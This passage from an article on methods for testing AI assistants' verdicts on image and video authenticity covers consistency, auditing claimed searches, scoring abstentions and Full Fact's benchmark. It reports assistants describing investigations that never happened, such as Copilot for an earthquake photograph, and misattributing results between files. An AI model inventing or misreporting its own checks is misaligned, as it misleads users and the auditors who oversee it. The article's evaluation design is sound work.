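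Comparing an assistant's answers across languages needs more care, because it may answer the same question differently even in one language. If it calls a certain video fake 30% of the time in every language, two separate answers will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Testers should therefore ask perhaps ten times in each language, each time in a new conversation, and check whether answers differ more between languages than within them.

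Testers can also ask about each genuine item ten times and report whether the assistant ever called it fake, since someone who wants to deny that it is real needs only one such answer.

### Did the search take place?

A correct verdict shouldn't excuse an invented investigation like the one Copilot described for the earthquake photograph. An auditor with access to the developer's record of the assistant's searches and scans can compare that record with every claim in the reply. The auditor should count claimed checks that never happened, checks whose results the assistant misreported, and results it attached to the wrong file.

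Outsiders without that record can still test for false claims. They can upload a screenshot with no camera metadata and see whether the assistant claims to have read any. They can upload a watermarked picture and an unmarked one in the same chat, in both orders, which is how Schenk found the fault in Gemini. They can also open every link the assistant gives and check whether the picture is on the page. These tests catch only some false claims, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a full audit.

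### The app or the developer interface?

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had tested their models through the developer interface. That interface lets testers specify an exact model version, automate thousands of questions and repeat them later, but most people use the app.

Testers could run the full set of items through the developer interface and submit a few hundred of them, chosen at random, to the app by hand, using new accounts without saved memories. If the results were close, the larger test would be a fair guide to the app; otherwise, the app's results should take priority. Testers should record the date, the subscription and the model shown on screen, because a company can change an app without notice. They could also test OpenAI's other objection, about links, by submitting some items both as links and as files.

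Grok is a special case because many people use it by tagging it in public posts. Testing it that way with new fakes would show those fakes to other users, so testers should use posts that are already circulating or ask in a private chat.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

Once a fact check is published, the test measures whether an assistant can find and use it, which is useful but different from judging authenticity without one. Stanford reports that, in a test on written claims, giving models summaries of fact checks more than tripled their accuracy on average. Full Fact separates the two abilities by asking both before and after a fact check is published. An authenticity test should do the same and record the time of every answer.

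Developers may train later models on a published test's items and answers. Testers could instead release a sample for others to inspect, keep the rest secret and replace it regularly. Private pictures would need replacing most often, because uploading one gives a copy to the company whose assistant is being tested.

### Who decides when "I can't tell" is right?

One way to test this behaviour is to compare the assistant with a panel of verification specialists. They would get the same file and tools as the assistant and a fixed time, say 20 minutes, but wouldn't know where the file came from. If they couldn't reach a verdict, the test would accept an abstention from the assistant.

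This method has a problem because some models now beat most people at judging certain pictures. If an assistant is right 95% of the time on photographs that the panel can't judge reliably, marking its verdicts as reckless would mark it down for being more accurate than the panel. A penalised score avoids this because it requires only knowing whether each item is authentic. It rewards an assistant for answering whenever its chance of being right is high enough, regardless of how well the panel could do.

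The panel of specialists would still be useful for judging abstentions. A penalised score gives zero to every "I can't tell", whether the evidence was poor or the assistant could have found the original with a reverse image search. The specialists can identify the cases where the assistant failed to look. They can also give credit for what *KGHaluBench* calls constructive abstention, in which the reply tells users how to find reliable information themselves.

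The right penalty for a mistake depends on how much harm the mistake would do. Testers could publish results for penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points and let newsrooms, courts and ordinary users pick the one that suits them.

Recognising an abstention takes care. Madhusudhan and colleagues searched replies for phrases such as "I don't know". On an authenticity test, that method might count "I don't know who took this, but somebody has altered it" as an abstention, although it contains a clear verdict. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that automatic graders can similarly reject right answers because the wording isn't on their list. Graders should record a separate result for each of the four questions about origin, alteration, caption and first appearance, and people should check a sample of any grading that an AI does.

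### Full Fact's benchmark

No public test yet does all this, but Full Fact has started one that covers part of it. Its paper *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a public, auditable test that puts the same questions to leading models every day and scores the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes communicating uncertainty, and consistency means giving materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of a question.

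Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported the first results in October 2026. The charity asked several chatbots questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff then assessed the repeated answers to 22 of those questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent over time.

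Full Fact describes these as factual and civic questions and doesn't mention asking the chatbots to judge pictures or recordings, so the results are weak evidence of how well chatbots judge authenticity. The charity plans more reports over the next year. Its fact-checkers already trace doubtful pictures and videos, and in the earlier trial they asked assistants about them before publishing. If they recorded every answer, including the correct ones and the abstentions, they could calculate error rates.
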